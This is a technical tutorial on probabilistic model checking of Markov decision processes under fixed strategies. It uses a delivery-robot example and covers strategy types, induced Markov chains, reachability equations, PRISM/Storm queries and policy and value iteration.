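# Probabilistic Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes under Fixed Strategies, and What the Results Show about Automated Decisions

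## Markov decision processes and the question a model checker answers

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for computing how likely a system is to behave in a stated way. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes the behaviour of interest, such as "the robot eventually crashes", in a formal language. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of that behaviour. It takes account of all the system's possible histories, whereas a simulation samples only some of them. Kwiatkowska and Parker count this as the method's main advantage in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*.

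A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for systems that combine chance and choice. Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957 with a problem about a factory machine, which Baier, Hermanns and Katoen retell in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. Chance determines whether the machine produces good or defective items and when it breaks down. Its owner decides on inspections and repairs, including whether to inspect the machine now or wait for a defective item to appear. A rule for making these decisions is called a strategy (also a "policy", "scheduler" or "adversary"). Once the owner settles on a strategy, only chance is left, so the probability of a breakdown this year is a single number.

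### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot at a junction, j, can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route usually ends in a delivery, d, but sometimes in a crash, c. The slow route rarely ends in a crash, but almost half the time it leads to a blocked path, b, where the robot can go back to the junction or push past the obstacle.

| State | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
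| j (junction) | fast | d 0.9, c 0.1 |
| j (junction) | slow | d 0.50, b 0.48, c 0.02 |
| b (blocked) | back | j 1 |
| b (blocked) | push | d 0.7, c 0.3 |
| d (delivered) | stay | d 1 |
| c (crashed) | stay | c 1 |

This table is almost a complete MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, a tuple (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L). S is the finite set of states, here {j, b, d, c}, s₀ is the initial state, here j, and Act is the set of actions. P takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states. For example, P(j, slow, b) = 0.48. P is a partial function because not every action is available in every state. P(b, fast) is undefined because a blocked robot has no fast route.

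The last two items, AP and L, supply labels. AP is a set of names, and L gives each state the names that hold there, so L(c) = {crashed}. Labels add little in a model with four states, but a realistic model may have thousands of states in which the robot has hit something, and a property that mentions "crashed" covers them all.

The table gives no probability for choosing fast over slow because the model leaves that choice open. This is the model's nondeterminism, and it does not mean that the two options are equally likely.

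States d and c are absorbing, meaning that their only action leads back to the same state with probability 1. Kwiatkowska and Parker require every state to have at least one action, and they add such a loop to any state where the system has stopped. Every history then continues forever, so the theory needs no separate case for histories that end.

Such a history is called a run (or "path"). It is a sequence of states and actions that starts at s₀ and in which every step has positive probability. In one run, the robot takes the action slow from j to b, back from b to j, and fast from j to d, where it stays.

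A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one action available in each state. Removing the action fast from the junction and the action push from the blocked state turns the robot's MDP into a Markov chain. Runs then have definite probabilities. The chance that the robot meets an obstacle, returns and then delivers on the second attempt is 0.48 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.24. In the full MDP, the same event has no probability until someone specifies how the robot chooses its actions. Kwiatkowska and Parker state the general rule that probabilities exist only after all the nondeterminism has been resolved.

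### Two questions about the same model

The question "How likely is the robot to crash?" is therefore incomplete for an MDP. To complete it, we can either find the smallest and largest crash probabilities over all possible strategies, or name one strategy and compute the crash probability under it.

Pr^σ(F crashed) is the probability that a run under the strategy σ eventually enters a state labelled "crashed".

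We write p(σ) for this number. Answering the first question means finding the minimum and maximum of p(σ) over all strategies σ. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines the numerical verification problem for MDPs this way. Answering the second question means finding p(σ) for a single σ.

The robot example shows the difference. If the robot always takes the fast route, it crashes with probability 0.1. If it takes the slow route and pushes whenever it meets an obstacle, the probability is 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.164. If it takes the slow route and always goes back to the junction when it meets an obstacle, the probability is about 0.038, found by solving a short equation because the robot may return any number of times. The last two values are the highest and lowest that any strategy can achieve, because the highest and lowest probabilities of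 reaching a target can always be achieved by strategies that look only at the current state.

The question an engineer should ask depends on what the open choices represent. Kwiatkowska and Parker list three possibilities: an environment with unknown probabilities, the order in which parallel components take their steps, and the decisions of a controller. In the first two cases the strategy is unknown, so a cautious engineer computes the worst case. The same applies when the choices are an attacker's. Analysts of bank security have modelled an attacker's moves as the open choices of an MDP and used a model checker to find the sequence of requests that best reveals a customer's PIN.

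A deployed decision-maker belongs to the third case, where the worst case can mislead. The robot in the corridor follows one strategy. Suppose its operator tolerates a crash probability of 0.05 per delivery. The maximum, 0.164, is over this limit, but it applies to a robot that pushes past obstacles, which this one may never do. The minimum, 0.038, shows only that some strategy meets the limit. If the robot tries the slow route first and, when it meets an obstacle, goes back and takes the fast one, it crashes with probability 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.068. This is over the operator's limit, which could not be determined from the maximum and minimum alone.

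The extremes settle some cases without any knowledge of the strategy. If the limit is 0.2, every robot passes, even one controlled by a neural network that nobody understands. No robot meets a limit of 0.03, so the only remedy is a clearer corridor or better brakes. A limit between 0.038 and 0.164 requires examining the strategy.

Volk and colleagues give a larger example, the children's board game First Orchard. The players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard, and their only real decision is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. The model has about 22,500 states. Volk and colleagues first computed a strategy that maximizes the probability of winning, which is 0.6314. With that strategy fixed, they found that the probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.7726. The maximum over all strategies is 0.9121, which is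 about 14 percentage points too high for players who play to win.

Fixing one agent's strategy does not always remove every choice. If the corridor also contains a pedestrian whose behaviour the model leaves open, fixing the robot's strategy yields a smaller MDP in which only the pedestrian's choices remain. The engineer again gets a minimum and a maximum, now over what the pedestrian might do.

Both kinds of answer are about the model. If the table says the robot crashes on one fast trip in ten, but the real robot crashes on one in five, the model checker will correctly calculate 0.1 from the table even though the real probability is 0.2. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, state that the guarantees of formal methods in general apply to the model and not to the actual system.

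### From randomised protocols to learned controllers

The field began with the question about all strategies. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to 1980s algorithms for checking randomised programs, in which networked computers flip coins to break ties, for instance when electing a leader. The order in which the computers took their steps was left open, so a proof had to hold for every order. Later work on hardware reliability mostly used plain Markov chains. In one early study of a fault-tolerant circuit design, model checking exposed a flaw in a previous analysis.

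In robotics, the open choices became the robot's own decisions, and engineers used model checkers to find good strategies as well as to check finished systems. One project repeatedly computed strategies this way inside the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes. More recently, researchers have turned to machine-learned components. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, list the verification of strategies learned by neural networks among their tool's applications. Because such a network's strategy has already been learned, the question about one given strategy becomes more important.

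### Writing the questions as queries

Two open-source model checkers, PRISM and Storm, appear throughout this literature. Work on PRISM started in Birmingham in 1998, with a first public release in 2001, and PRISM 4.11 came out on 9 October 2026. Storm is about a decade old. Volk and colleagues, who include several of its developers, recommend it for its speed and for its Python interface, which makes it easy to build into other programs. Version 1.14.0 of Storm (2026) dates from 20 August. Storm also reads models in PRISM's language, so one file can serve both tools. The robot looks like this:

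```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 = j, 1 = b, 2 = d, 3 = c

  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.48:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [back] s=1 -> (s'=0);
  [push] s=1 -> 0.7:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=3);
  [stay] s>1 -> true;
endmodule

label "blocked"   = s=1;
label "delivered" = s=2;
label "crashed"   = s=3;
```

Each command has an action in square brackets, a condition under which the action is available, and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The notation s' means the next value of s. The file represents a choice at the junction as two commands with the same condition, s=0.

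The question about all strategies takes two queries, and the question about one strategy takes a third:

```
Pmin=? [ F "crashed" ]
Pmax=? [ F "crashed" ]
P=?    [ F "crashed" ]
```

F means "eventually". The first two queries apply to the MDP and return roughly 0.038 and 0.164. The third applies to a Markov chain, which has only one probability to return. The brackets can also contain G ("always"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). A number after the operator limits the steps. For the robot that takes the slow route and always goes back, the chance of a crash within three steps is `P=? [ F<=3 "crashed" ]`, which gives 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.02 = 0.0296. The chance of a delivery without meeting an obstacle is `P=? [ !"blocked" U "delivered" ]`, which gives 0.5. Engineers can also nest the operators to describe more complex behaviour, but this requires an extra construction with automata.

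A query can contain a limit in place of the question mark, and the result is then true or false. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* states that a bound on an MDP holds only if it holds for all strategies. So `P<=0.05 [ F "crashed" ]` is false for the robot, because the probability of a crash is higher than 0.05 under some strategies. `P>0.05 [ F "crashed" ]` is also false, because the probability is lower under others. On a Markov chain, exactly one of the two is true. A false result for an MDP therefore doesn't show whether the robot meets the limit under the strategy it actually follows.

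To ask about one strategy, the engineer has to give the tool the Markov chain that the strategy produces. For a robot that always goes slow and back, the engineer only has to delete the lines for fast and push and change the first word of the file from `mdp` to `dtmc` (discrete-time Markov chain). For larger models, Storm has a function that applies a strategy to an MDP and returns the resulting chain. Volk and colleagues used this function to obtain their figure for the cherries.

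If a user changes the file's first word to `dtmc` but forgets to delete the lines, PRISM treats overlapping commands as equally likely. The resulting crash probability of about 0.109 looks plausible, but it is the probability for a robot that chooses among its options with equal probability every time.

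## How a strategy turns choices into a Markov chain

Deleting lines from the model file works for a robot that always takes the same action in the same place. It does not work for a robot that takes the slow route first and the fast one after meeting an obstacle, or for one that chooses by tossing a coin, because both robots need both of the junction's lines. Each robot's strategy still yields one Markov chain and one crash probability, but building the chain takes more than deleting lines.

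### Four kinds of strategy

A strategy is a function σ that maps a history (the states and actions so far) to a probability distribution over the actions available in the current state. We write σ(h, a) for the probability of picking action a after history h. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker classify strategies by their use of randomness and memory. A deterministic strategy gives probability 1 to a single action after every history, and a randomised one may spread the probability over several. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory strategy also depends on a memory with finitely many values, which it updates at each step.

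Some strategies fit none of these classes. For example, a robot that takes the fast route with probability 1/(n+1) on its nth visit to the junction would have to count its visits without limit. The definition also assumes that each choice can depend on the whole state, but a robot with a poor camera observes only part of it.

The delivery robot can illustrate all four combinations. From here on, it always goes back when it meets an obstacle, so only its choice at the junction varies.

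| Choice at the junction | Memory | Type | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| always fast | none | deterministic | 0.1 |
| always slow | none | deterministic | 1/26 ≈ 0.0385 |
| a fair coin at every visit | none | randomised | 3/38 ≈ 0.0789 |
| slow until the first obstacle, then fast | two values | deterministic | 0.068 |
| one fair coin at the start, then the same route every time | two values | randomised | 9/130 ≈ 0.0692 |

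Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, define the probability of a history under a fixed strategy as the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the strategy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. For the robot that tosses a coin at every visit, the history in which it goes slow, meets an obstacle, goes back, goes fast and crashes has probability 0.5 × 0.48 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.012. The crash probability is the sum of these products over every history that ends in a crash.

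A strategy's choices after histories that it never produces do not affect the sum. A robot that always goes fast never meets an obstacle, so it crashes with probability 0.1 whether its strategy at an obstacle is to go back or to push. Main and Randour call two strategies that differ only in this way outcome-equivalent. A crash probability therefore does not show what a decision-maker would do in situations that its own choices prevent it from reaching.

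### The chain for a memoryless strategy

There are infinitely many histories that end in a crash, since the robot can return to the junction any number of times. A model checker avoids listing them by working with a chain. For a memoryless strategy, the chain has the same states as the MDP, and the probability of moving from s to t is a weighted average over the actions:

P^σ(s, t) = Σₐ σ(s, a) · P(s, a, t)

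The sum runs over the actions a available in s. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this formula to check strategies that neural networks have learned. In their example, an agent picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from the first position to the second with probability 0.2. The agent's other action never leads there, so the chain makes this move with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the strategy is deterministic, only one term of the sum is left, and applying the formula means deleting the unused lines.

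For the robot that tosses a fair coin at every visit, the junction's row of the chain is:

- to d: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70
- to b: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24
- to c: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06

Let x be the probability of a crash starting from the junction. The robot can crash at once, or it can meet an obstacle, return to the junction and face the same probability x again. So x = 0.06 + 0.24x, which gives x = 0.06/0.76 = 3/38. For the robot that always goes slow, x = 0.02 + 0.48x, which gives x = 1/26. Larger chains have one such equation per state.

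Simplifying a randomised strategy by assuming that it always takes its most likely action can change the result. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with the full calculation on three games. The results agreed for two of them. In the third, Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and has to dodge falling objects. The shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1. The query had no time limit, so the likely explanation is that rare missteps make a collision certain eventually. The shortcut also produced only 8,192 of the 40,960 states in the full chain.

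### The chain for a strategy with memory

A robot with memory may act differently on two visits to the same state, so the chain has to keep those visits apart. Following Main and Randour, a finite-memory strategy consists of:

- a finite set M of memory values, with a starting value or a probability distribution over starting values
- a choice function, where choice(m, s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the memory holds m
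- an update function, where update(m, s, a, n) is the probability that the memory then changes from m to n

The states of the induced chain are pairs (s, m) of a state and a memory value. Each step multiplies three probabilities and sums over the actions:

P^σ((s, m), (t, n)) = Σₐ choice(m, s, a) · P(s, a, t) · update(m, s, a, n)

For the robot that goes slow until its first obstacle and fast afterwards, M = {0, 1}. The memory starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the robot goes back. In PRISM's language the memory is simply a second variable:

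```
dtmc

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 = j, 1 = b, 2 = d, 3 = c
  m : [0..1] init 0;  // 1 = has met an obstacle

  [slow] s=0 & m=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.48:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [fast] s=0 & m=1 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [back] s=1 -> (s'=0) & (m'=1);
  [stay] s>1 -> true;
endmodule

label "crashed" = s=3;
```

The two commands for the junction no longer overlap, because each requires a different value of m. The query `P=? [ F "crashed" ]` returns 0.068, which matches the earlier hand calculation. The robot can reach seven of the eight possible pairs. It never reaches (b, 1), because after one obstacle it takes the fast route, which has no obstacles.

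With |S| states and |M| memory values, the chain has at most |S| × |M| states, so two memory values can at most double the number of states. A memory that records ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, which could turn the 22,500 states of the First Orchard game into about 23 million. When the memory is the entire history, as when a chatbot rereads the conversation before each reply, the number of state-memory pairs has no fixed limit. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) defines the induced chain for this general case, with the histories themselves as its states. If the strategy is memoryless, the chain behaves the same way after any two histories that end in the same state, so it can be reduced to the states of the MDP.

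Gross and Spieker avoid the growth by requiring that the learned strategy have no memory. PRISM does handle memory in the strategies it computes, and it can export the resulting chain. According to PRISM's *Strategies* manual page, the state numbers in the exported file refer to the pairs, not to the states of the original MDP.

### One coin or many

Knowing that the robot "picks the fast route half the time" is not enough to work out its crash probability, because the robot may toss a new coin at every visit to the junction or toss one coin at the start and stick to the result. If the operator's limit on this probability is 0.07, the robot meets it only if it tosses a single coin at the start.

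Both robots take the fast route on their first visit with probability 0.5, so both crash on that first attempt with probability 0.06 and meet an obstacle with probability 0.24. After an obstacle, the robot with many coins returns to the junction and tosses again, so its probability of a crash is again 3/38. The robot with one coin can only have met an obstacle if its toss gave the slow route, so it takes that route again, and its probability of a crash from there is 1/26.

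- a new coin at every visit: 0.06 + 0.24 × 3/38 ≈ 0.0789
- one coin at the start: 0.06 + 0.24 × 1/26 ≈ 0.0692

The robot with many coins tosses repeatedly, so it has more chances to take the fast, more dangerous route. It takes that route at some point in about 66% of its runs, compared with 50% for the robot with one coin.

In the chain for the single coin, the memory holds the result of the toss and never changes. The chain therefore consists of two separate chains, one for each route. Its crash probability is the average of 0.1 and 1/26, but this averaging does not work for the repeated coin.

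Kuhn's theorem, from game theory, states that for every strategy that randomises only at the start, there is one that randomises step by step and gives each history the same probability as the original does, and vice versa. The robot with one coin, for example, is equivalent to a robot that tosses a coin on its first visit and takes the slow route on every later one. Conversely, the robot with many coins is equivalent to one that decides at the start how many times it will try the slow route before switching to the fast one: zero times with probability 1/2, once with probability 1/4, twice with probability 1/8, and so on.

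That number has no upper limit, so no finite memory can hold it. Main and Randour prove that Kuhn's theorem fails for finite-memory strategies for a similar reason. A strategy that randomises only when it sets its initial memory can always be rewritten as one that randomises its actions, though this may require exponentially more memory. The reverse is not always possible. An engineer modelling a randomised decision-maker therefore has to find out when it randomises as well as how often it picks each action.

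### Which goals need memory or randomness

For many goals, a model checker can find the best strategy by searching only strategies of a simple kind. Trying every possible strategy would be infeasible.

*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) states the standard theorem that memoryless deterministic strategies suffice to maximise or minimise the probability of reaching a target. The best achievable probability from a state onwards is the same on every visit, however the robot got there, so an action that is best on one visit is best on all of them. Randomising between two actions gives an average of their values, which is never better than the better of the two. The robot has four memoryless deterministic strategies, because it has two options at the junction and two at the obstacle. In general, the number of such strategies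 can grow exponentially with the number of states, but it is always finite. Some strategy therefore attains the highest probability rather than only approaching it, as *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (2023) points out.

Kwiatkowska and Parker note that extracting a best strategy takes more care for maximum probabilities than for minimum ones. Suppose the robot could also wait at the junction. Waiting ties with the best action because the robot can still take that action afterwards, but if the robot always waits, it never delivers anything.

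**Step bounds.** Suppose the robot has to deliver within three steps. The fast route succeeds with probability 0.9. A better plan is to try the slow route first and, if there is an obstacle, go back and use the last step for the fast route. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.932. It takes different actions at the same junction, so it needs memory. Without memory, the robot's best strategy is to choose the fast route at random with probability about 0.92, which gives a success probability of only 0.901.

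The robot should now choose slow with three or more steps left and fast with one or two, so it only needs to remember how many steps remain. Hahn and Hartmanns explain that the traditional method builds a counter of the remaining steps into the model, which multiplies the number of states by up to the size of the bound and often exhausts the computer's memory. They give three algorithms that avoid this. Finding the best strategy requires the counter, but if the strategy is already fixed and memoryless, a model checker can use the original chain to compute the probability for any step bound.

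**Temporal-logic properties.** Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines operators such as F, X and U to describe whole runs. One LTL property is that the robot meets exactly one obstacle and then delivers:

```
!"blocked" U ("blocked" & X (!"blocked" U "delivered"))
```

The best strategy is to go slow, go back and then go fast, which succeeds with probability 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.432. The best strategy without memory is to go slow and push, which succeeds with probability 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.336. Finite memory is always enough for an LTL property, because a finite automaton can track the run's progress towards satisfying it, and the automaton's state serves as the memory. The goal then becomes a "parity objective", a condition on which pairs of a model state and an automaton state the run visits infinitely often. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) lists parity objectives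 among those for which some best strategy uses no randomness and no memory beyond the current pair.

A strategy may need randomness to meet several requirements at once. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example with two targets and three actions. The first action reaches only the first target, with probability 0.6. The second reaches only the second target, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the requirements are at least 0.55 for the first target and 0.25 for the second, no single action meets both. Choosing between the first and third actions by flipping a fair coin meets both exactly.

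Etessami and colleagues prove that when a run stops on reaching a target, as in this example, a memoryless randomised strategy can achieve anything that a more complex one can. Otherwise the strategy may also need memory. Suppose the robot's operator accepts a crash probability of at most 0.07 and wants the robot to meet an obstacle in at most 25% of runs. A deterministic robot crashes too often if it tries the fast route first, and meets an obstacle in 48% of runs if it tries the slow route first. The robot that tosses one coin at the start satisfies both requirements, with a crash probability of 0.0692 and an obstacle in 24% of runs. The robot that tosses a new coin at every visit can't satisfy both, even with a biased coin, because any bias that keeps obstacles below 25% raises the crash probability above 0.077.

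With many targets, the memory has to record which ones the run has already visited, which generally requires exponentially many memory values (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*). But the randomness can stay simple. Main and Randour (2025) show that, for a broad class of goals, randomly choosing at the start between at most d + 1 deterministic strategies is enough to balance d quantities. In their example, a commuter can cycle or take a train that a strike may delay, and wants to be on time with a probability above 90% and travel for less than 27 time units on average. No deterministic strategy achieves both, but a random choice between always taking the train and giving up on it after two attempts does.

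**Exact probabilities.** *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) proves that a strategy can also need memory or randomness to achieve an exact probability. No memoryless deterministic strategy makes the robot crash with probability exactly 0.05, but the robot can achieve this by going fast with probability 3/28 at every visit and slow otherwise.

### Deployed strategies need not be simple

All these results show that some strategy of a simple kind is as good as any other for a given goal. A deployed decision-maker may not follow such a strategy. It may be far from optimal, use memory that doesn't help it, or randomise for reasons unrelated to the goal. For example, the strategies in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) run on quantum circuits, where the randomness comes from measurement and hardware noise.

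An engineer who does not know the robot's strategy might watch the robot, count how often it picks each action, and build a memoryless strategy with the same frequencies. The robot that switches from slow to fast after its first obstacle visits the junction an average of 1.48 times per run and goes fast an average of 0.48 times, or on about 32% of visits. A memoryless robot that goes fast with that probability at every visit has exactly the same probability of crashing, 0.068. Etessami and colleagues use the same ratio of expected visits in their proof that memoryless strategies suffice when runs stop at their targets.

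The match does not extend to other questions about the same robot. The substitute meets an obstacle in about 32% of runs, compared with 48% for the real robot. It crashes on its first step with probability 0.046, compared with 0.02 for the real robot. The substitute also becomes inaccurate if the corridor changes. With fewer obstacles, the real robot would switch to the fast route less often, while the substitute would still choose it on 32% of its visits.

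## Computing the probability of reaching a set of states

Once a strategy has turned an MDP into a Markov chain, a model checker finds a reachability probability in two stages. It searches the chain's graph for states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, then solves a system of linear equations, one for each remaining state. The earlier hand calculation for the delivery robot skipped the first stage because a person can see that a robot which has already delivered will not crash. A program must identify such states explicitly, or the equations can have more than one solution.

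### States where the answer is certain

Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching the target from state s. Here the target is the crash state c, and the robot always takes the actions slow and back. The first search marks c, then works backwards, marking every state that can move to a marked state in one step, until it finds no more. It marks the junction j, which can lead to c, and the blocked path b, which leads to j. It never marks d, because a robot that has delivered stays where it is, so x(d) = 0.

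The second search finds the states from which the probability of reaching the target is 1. In a finite Markov chain, a run that never reaches the target will almost surely enter a state from which the target is unreachable. A state therefore has value 1 exactly when every path from it to a value-0 state passes through the target first. The robot can deliver from both j and b, so only c has value 1.

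PRISM runs these two searches under the names Prob0 and Prob1. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that the searches save time and reduce rounding errors. Because the searches depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are, answers of 0 and 1 are also unusually robust. If obstacles turn up on 30% of slow trips instead of 48%, x(d) is still 0. These answers can be wrong only if the model leaves out a move that can happen or includes one that can't.

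An answer of 1 may also mean that the query needs an end point, such as one delivery or a number of steps. Suppose the model sent the robot back to the junction after every delivery. A crash would then be possible from every state, so no state would have value 0. The second search would return 1 for both a careful robot and a reckless one, because both eventually crash given unlimited deliveries. Over ten deliveries, the robot that always goes slow and back crashes with probability 1 − (25/26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.32, and the one that always goes fast crashes with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

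### One equation for each remaining state

For every state that the searches leave undecided, the probability is a weighted average over the next states:

x(s) = Σₜ P^σ(s, t) · x(t)

With x(c) = 1 and x(d) = 0 already known, the robot's two equations are:

- x(j) = 0.02 · 1 + 0.50 · 0 + 0.48 · x(b)
- x(b) = x(j)

Substituting the second into the first gives x = 0.02 + 0.48x, so 0.52x = 0.02 and x = 1/26 ≈ 0.0385.

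For larger chains, it helps to write the system in matrix form as x = Ax + b. The matrix A holds the probabilities of moving between undecided states, and the vector b holds each state's probability of reaching the target in one step. The solution is (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. The entries of the inverse are the expected numbers of visits to each state. The robot visits the junction 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92 times per run on average, and each visit carries a crash risk of 0.02, which again gives a total risk of 0.0385, roughly half of it from repeat visits.

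If the program skips the first search, the equation for d becomes x(d) = x(d), which any number satisfies. If x(d) = 1, the equation for the junction gives x(j) = 1, so the program could report that the robot is certain to crash when it actually delivers 96% of the time. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting every state's value to 1 satisfies the equations in any model, and that the true probabilities are the smallest solution.

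Fixing the value-0 states at 0 removes the false solutions. Katoen proves this in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* by taking the difference v between any two solutions, which must satisfy v = Av. For the robot, applying A twice multiplies any vector by 0.48, so v = 0.48v. This means v must be 0 and the two solutions are the same. In general, a run has some chance of leaving the undecided states from any one of them, so repeated multiplication by A shrinks every vector towards 0.

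Some chains are even easier to solve. The robot that switches from slow to fast after its first obstacle never returns to the same pair of state and memory value before it finishes, so its equations can be solved one at a time, starting from the end. The earlier hand calculation reached 0.068 this way.

An "until" property needs only one change. To find the probability of delivering without meeting an obstacle, the program sets x(b) to 0, because a run that enters b has already failed. With d as the target, the junction's equation gives 0.50 directly.

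Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving linear equations, is too slow for large chains. PRISM instead starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly, which leaves the problem of deciding when the result is accurate enough.

### Limiting the number of steps

The probability of a crash within a given number of steps requires no equations to be solved. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in c and 0 everywhere else. With n steps left, it is the weighted average of the next states' probabilities with n − 1 steps left. For the robot that always goes slow and back:

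| Steps allowed | Crash probability from j | Crash probability from b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0296 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.0296 | 0.0296 |
| 5 | 0.0342 | 0.0296 |
| no limit | 0.0385 | 0.0385 |

The entry for five steps, for example, is 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.0296 ≈ 0.0342. Each row is the previous row multiplied by the chain's transition matrix, so a limit of a thousand steps takes a thousand multiplications.

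The program can also work forwards, starting with a robot at j and computing the probability that it is in each state after each step. After three steps the robot is at b with probability 0.2304, at d with probability 0.74 and at c with probability 0.0296. Katoen notes that this method needs a slightly modified chain, in which a run that reaches the target stays there. A crashed robot already stays where it is, but a blocked one doesn't. In the unmodified chain, the robot is never at b after two steps, because it has either gone back or finished, yet it has met an obstacle in 48% of runs. Making b absorbing keeps those runs at b, so they are counted.

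### The best and worst strategies

If no strategy is given, each state's value depends on which action comes next. The minimum probability satisfies

x(s) = minₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t)

for every undecided state, and the maximum satisfies the same equation with max in place of min. These are the Bellman equations, named after the Richard Bellman of the factory machine. For the robot's lowest crash probability they are:

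- x(j) = min(0.1, 0.02 + 0.48 · x(b))
- x(b) = min(x(j), 0.3)

The choices are fast or slow at the junction and back or push at the obstacle. For the lowest probability, we assume that going back gives a lower value than pushing. Then x(b) = x(j), and the slow route gives x(j) = 0.02 + 0.48x(j), so x(j) = 1/26. This is below both 0.1, the value of the fast route, and 0.3, the value of pushing, so the assumption was right. For the highest probability, we assume that pushing gives the higher value, so x(b) = 0.3. The slow route then gives x(j) = 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.164. This is above 0.1 and below 0.3, so the slow route and pushing give the highest probability. The values 1/26 and 0.164 are the two extremes given earlier.

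Guessing doesn't scale, and model checkers use one of three methods. Policy iteration starts with any memoryless strategy, computes its probabilities from the linear equations, switches each state to the action that looks best given those probabilities, and repeats. Suppose it starts with a robot that goes fast and pushes, and looks for the minimum:

1. The values are 0.1 at j and 0.3 at b. Going back from b would give 0.1, so the robot switches from push to back.
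2. The values are now 0.1 at both. The slow route would give 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.068, so the robot switches from fast to slow.
3. The values are now 1/26 at both, and no switch improves them.

The calculation for one fixed strategy is therefore part of the calculation for all strategies. The number of strategies can be enormous, but policy iteration usually tries very few. In tests by Forejt and colleagues on eight problems with 166,016 to 1,870,338 states, it tried between 1 and 52.

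Value iteration extends the step table by taking the minimum or maximum over actions in every row, until the rows stop changing much. Linear programming replaces each minimum or maximum with one inequality per action. For the highest crash probability, it finds the smallest numbers that satisfy x(j) ≥ 0.1, x(j) ≥ 0.02 + 0.48 · x(b), x(b) ≥ x(j) and x(b) ≥ 0.3. In theory linear programming is the best of the three methods, because it takes polynomial time, while the other two can take exponential time. But *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares them on three sets of benchmarks and recommends value iteration as the default, in a variant that also checks the accuracy of its results.

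### A robot that is safe because it waits

Suppose the robot can also stay at the junction. In the model file this takes one more line:

```
[wait] s=0 -> true;
```

The maximum crash probability is still 0.164, but the minimum falls from 1/26 to 0, which is achieved by waiting forever. The graph search alone shows that the minimum is 0. For minimum probabilities, it marks a state only if every action there can lead to a marked state. The action wait leads only to j, so the search doesn't mark j. The action back also leads only to j, so the search doesn't mark b either.

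Before this change, every run ended in a delivery or a crash with probability 1, so either probability determined the other. With waiting allowed, they have to be computed separately. In this table, the robot always goes back from an obstacle:

| Choice at the junction | Crash | Delivery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait forever | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one fair coin at the start: wait forever or always slow | 0.019 | 0.481 | 0.5 |
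| at each step, wait with probability 0.9, otherwise slow | 0.038 | 0.962 | 0 |
| always slow | 0.038 | 0.962 | 0 |
| always fast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The robot with the coin is half as likely to crash as the one that always goes slow, but it also makes half as many deliveries. Both average one crash for every 25 deliveries. The hesitant robot in the third row has the same probabilities as the always-slow robot, because delay doesn't affect the result of a query without a time limit. With a limit of three steps, the hesitant robot delivers with probability 0.138, compared with 0.74 for the always-slow robot.

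One remedy is to combine the danger and the task in a single property. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do this for a robot on a small grid by computing the maximum probability that it reaches its goal while avoiding a hazard. A robot that never moves scores 0. However, the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In the corridor, a robot that waits forever and one that crashes every time would both score 0, though an operator would presumably prefer the first.

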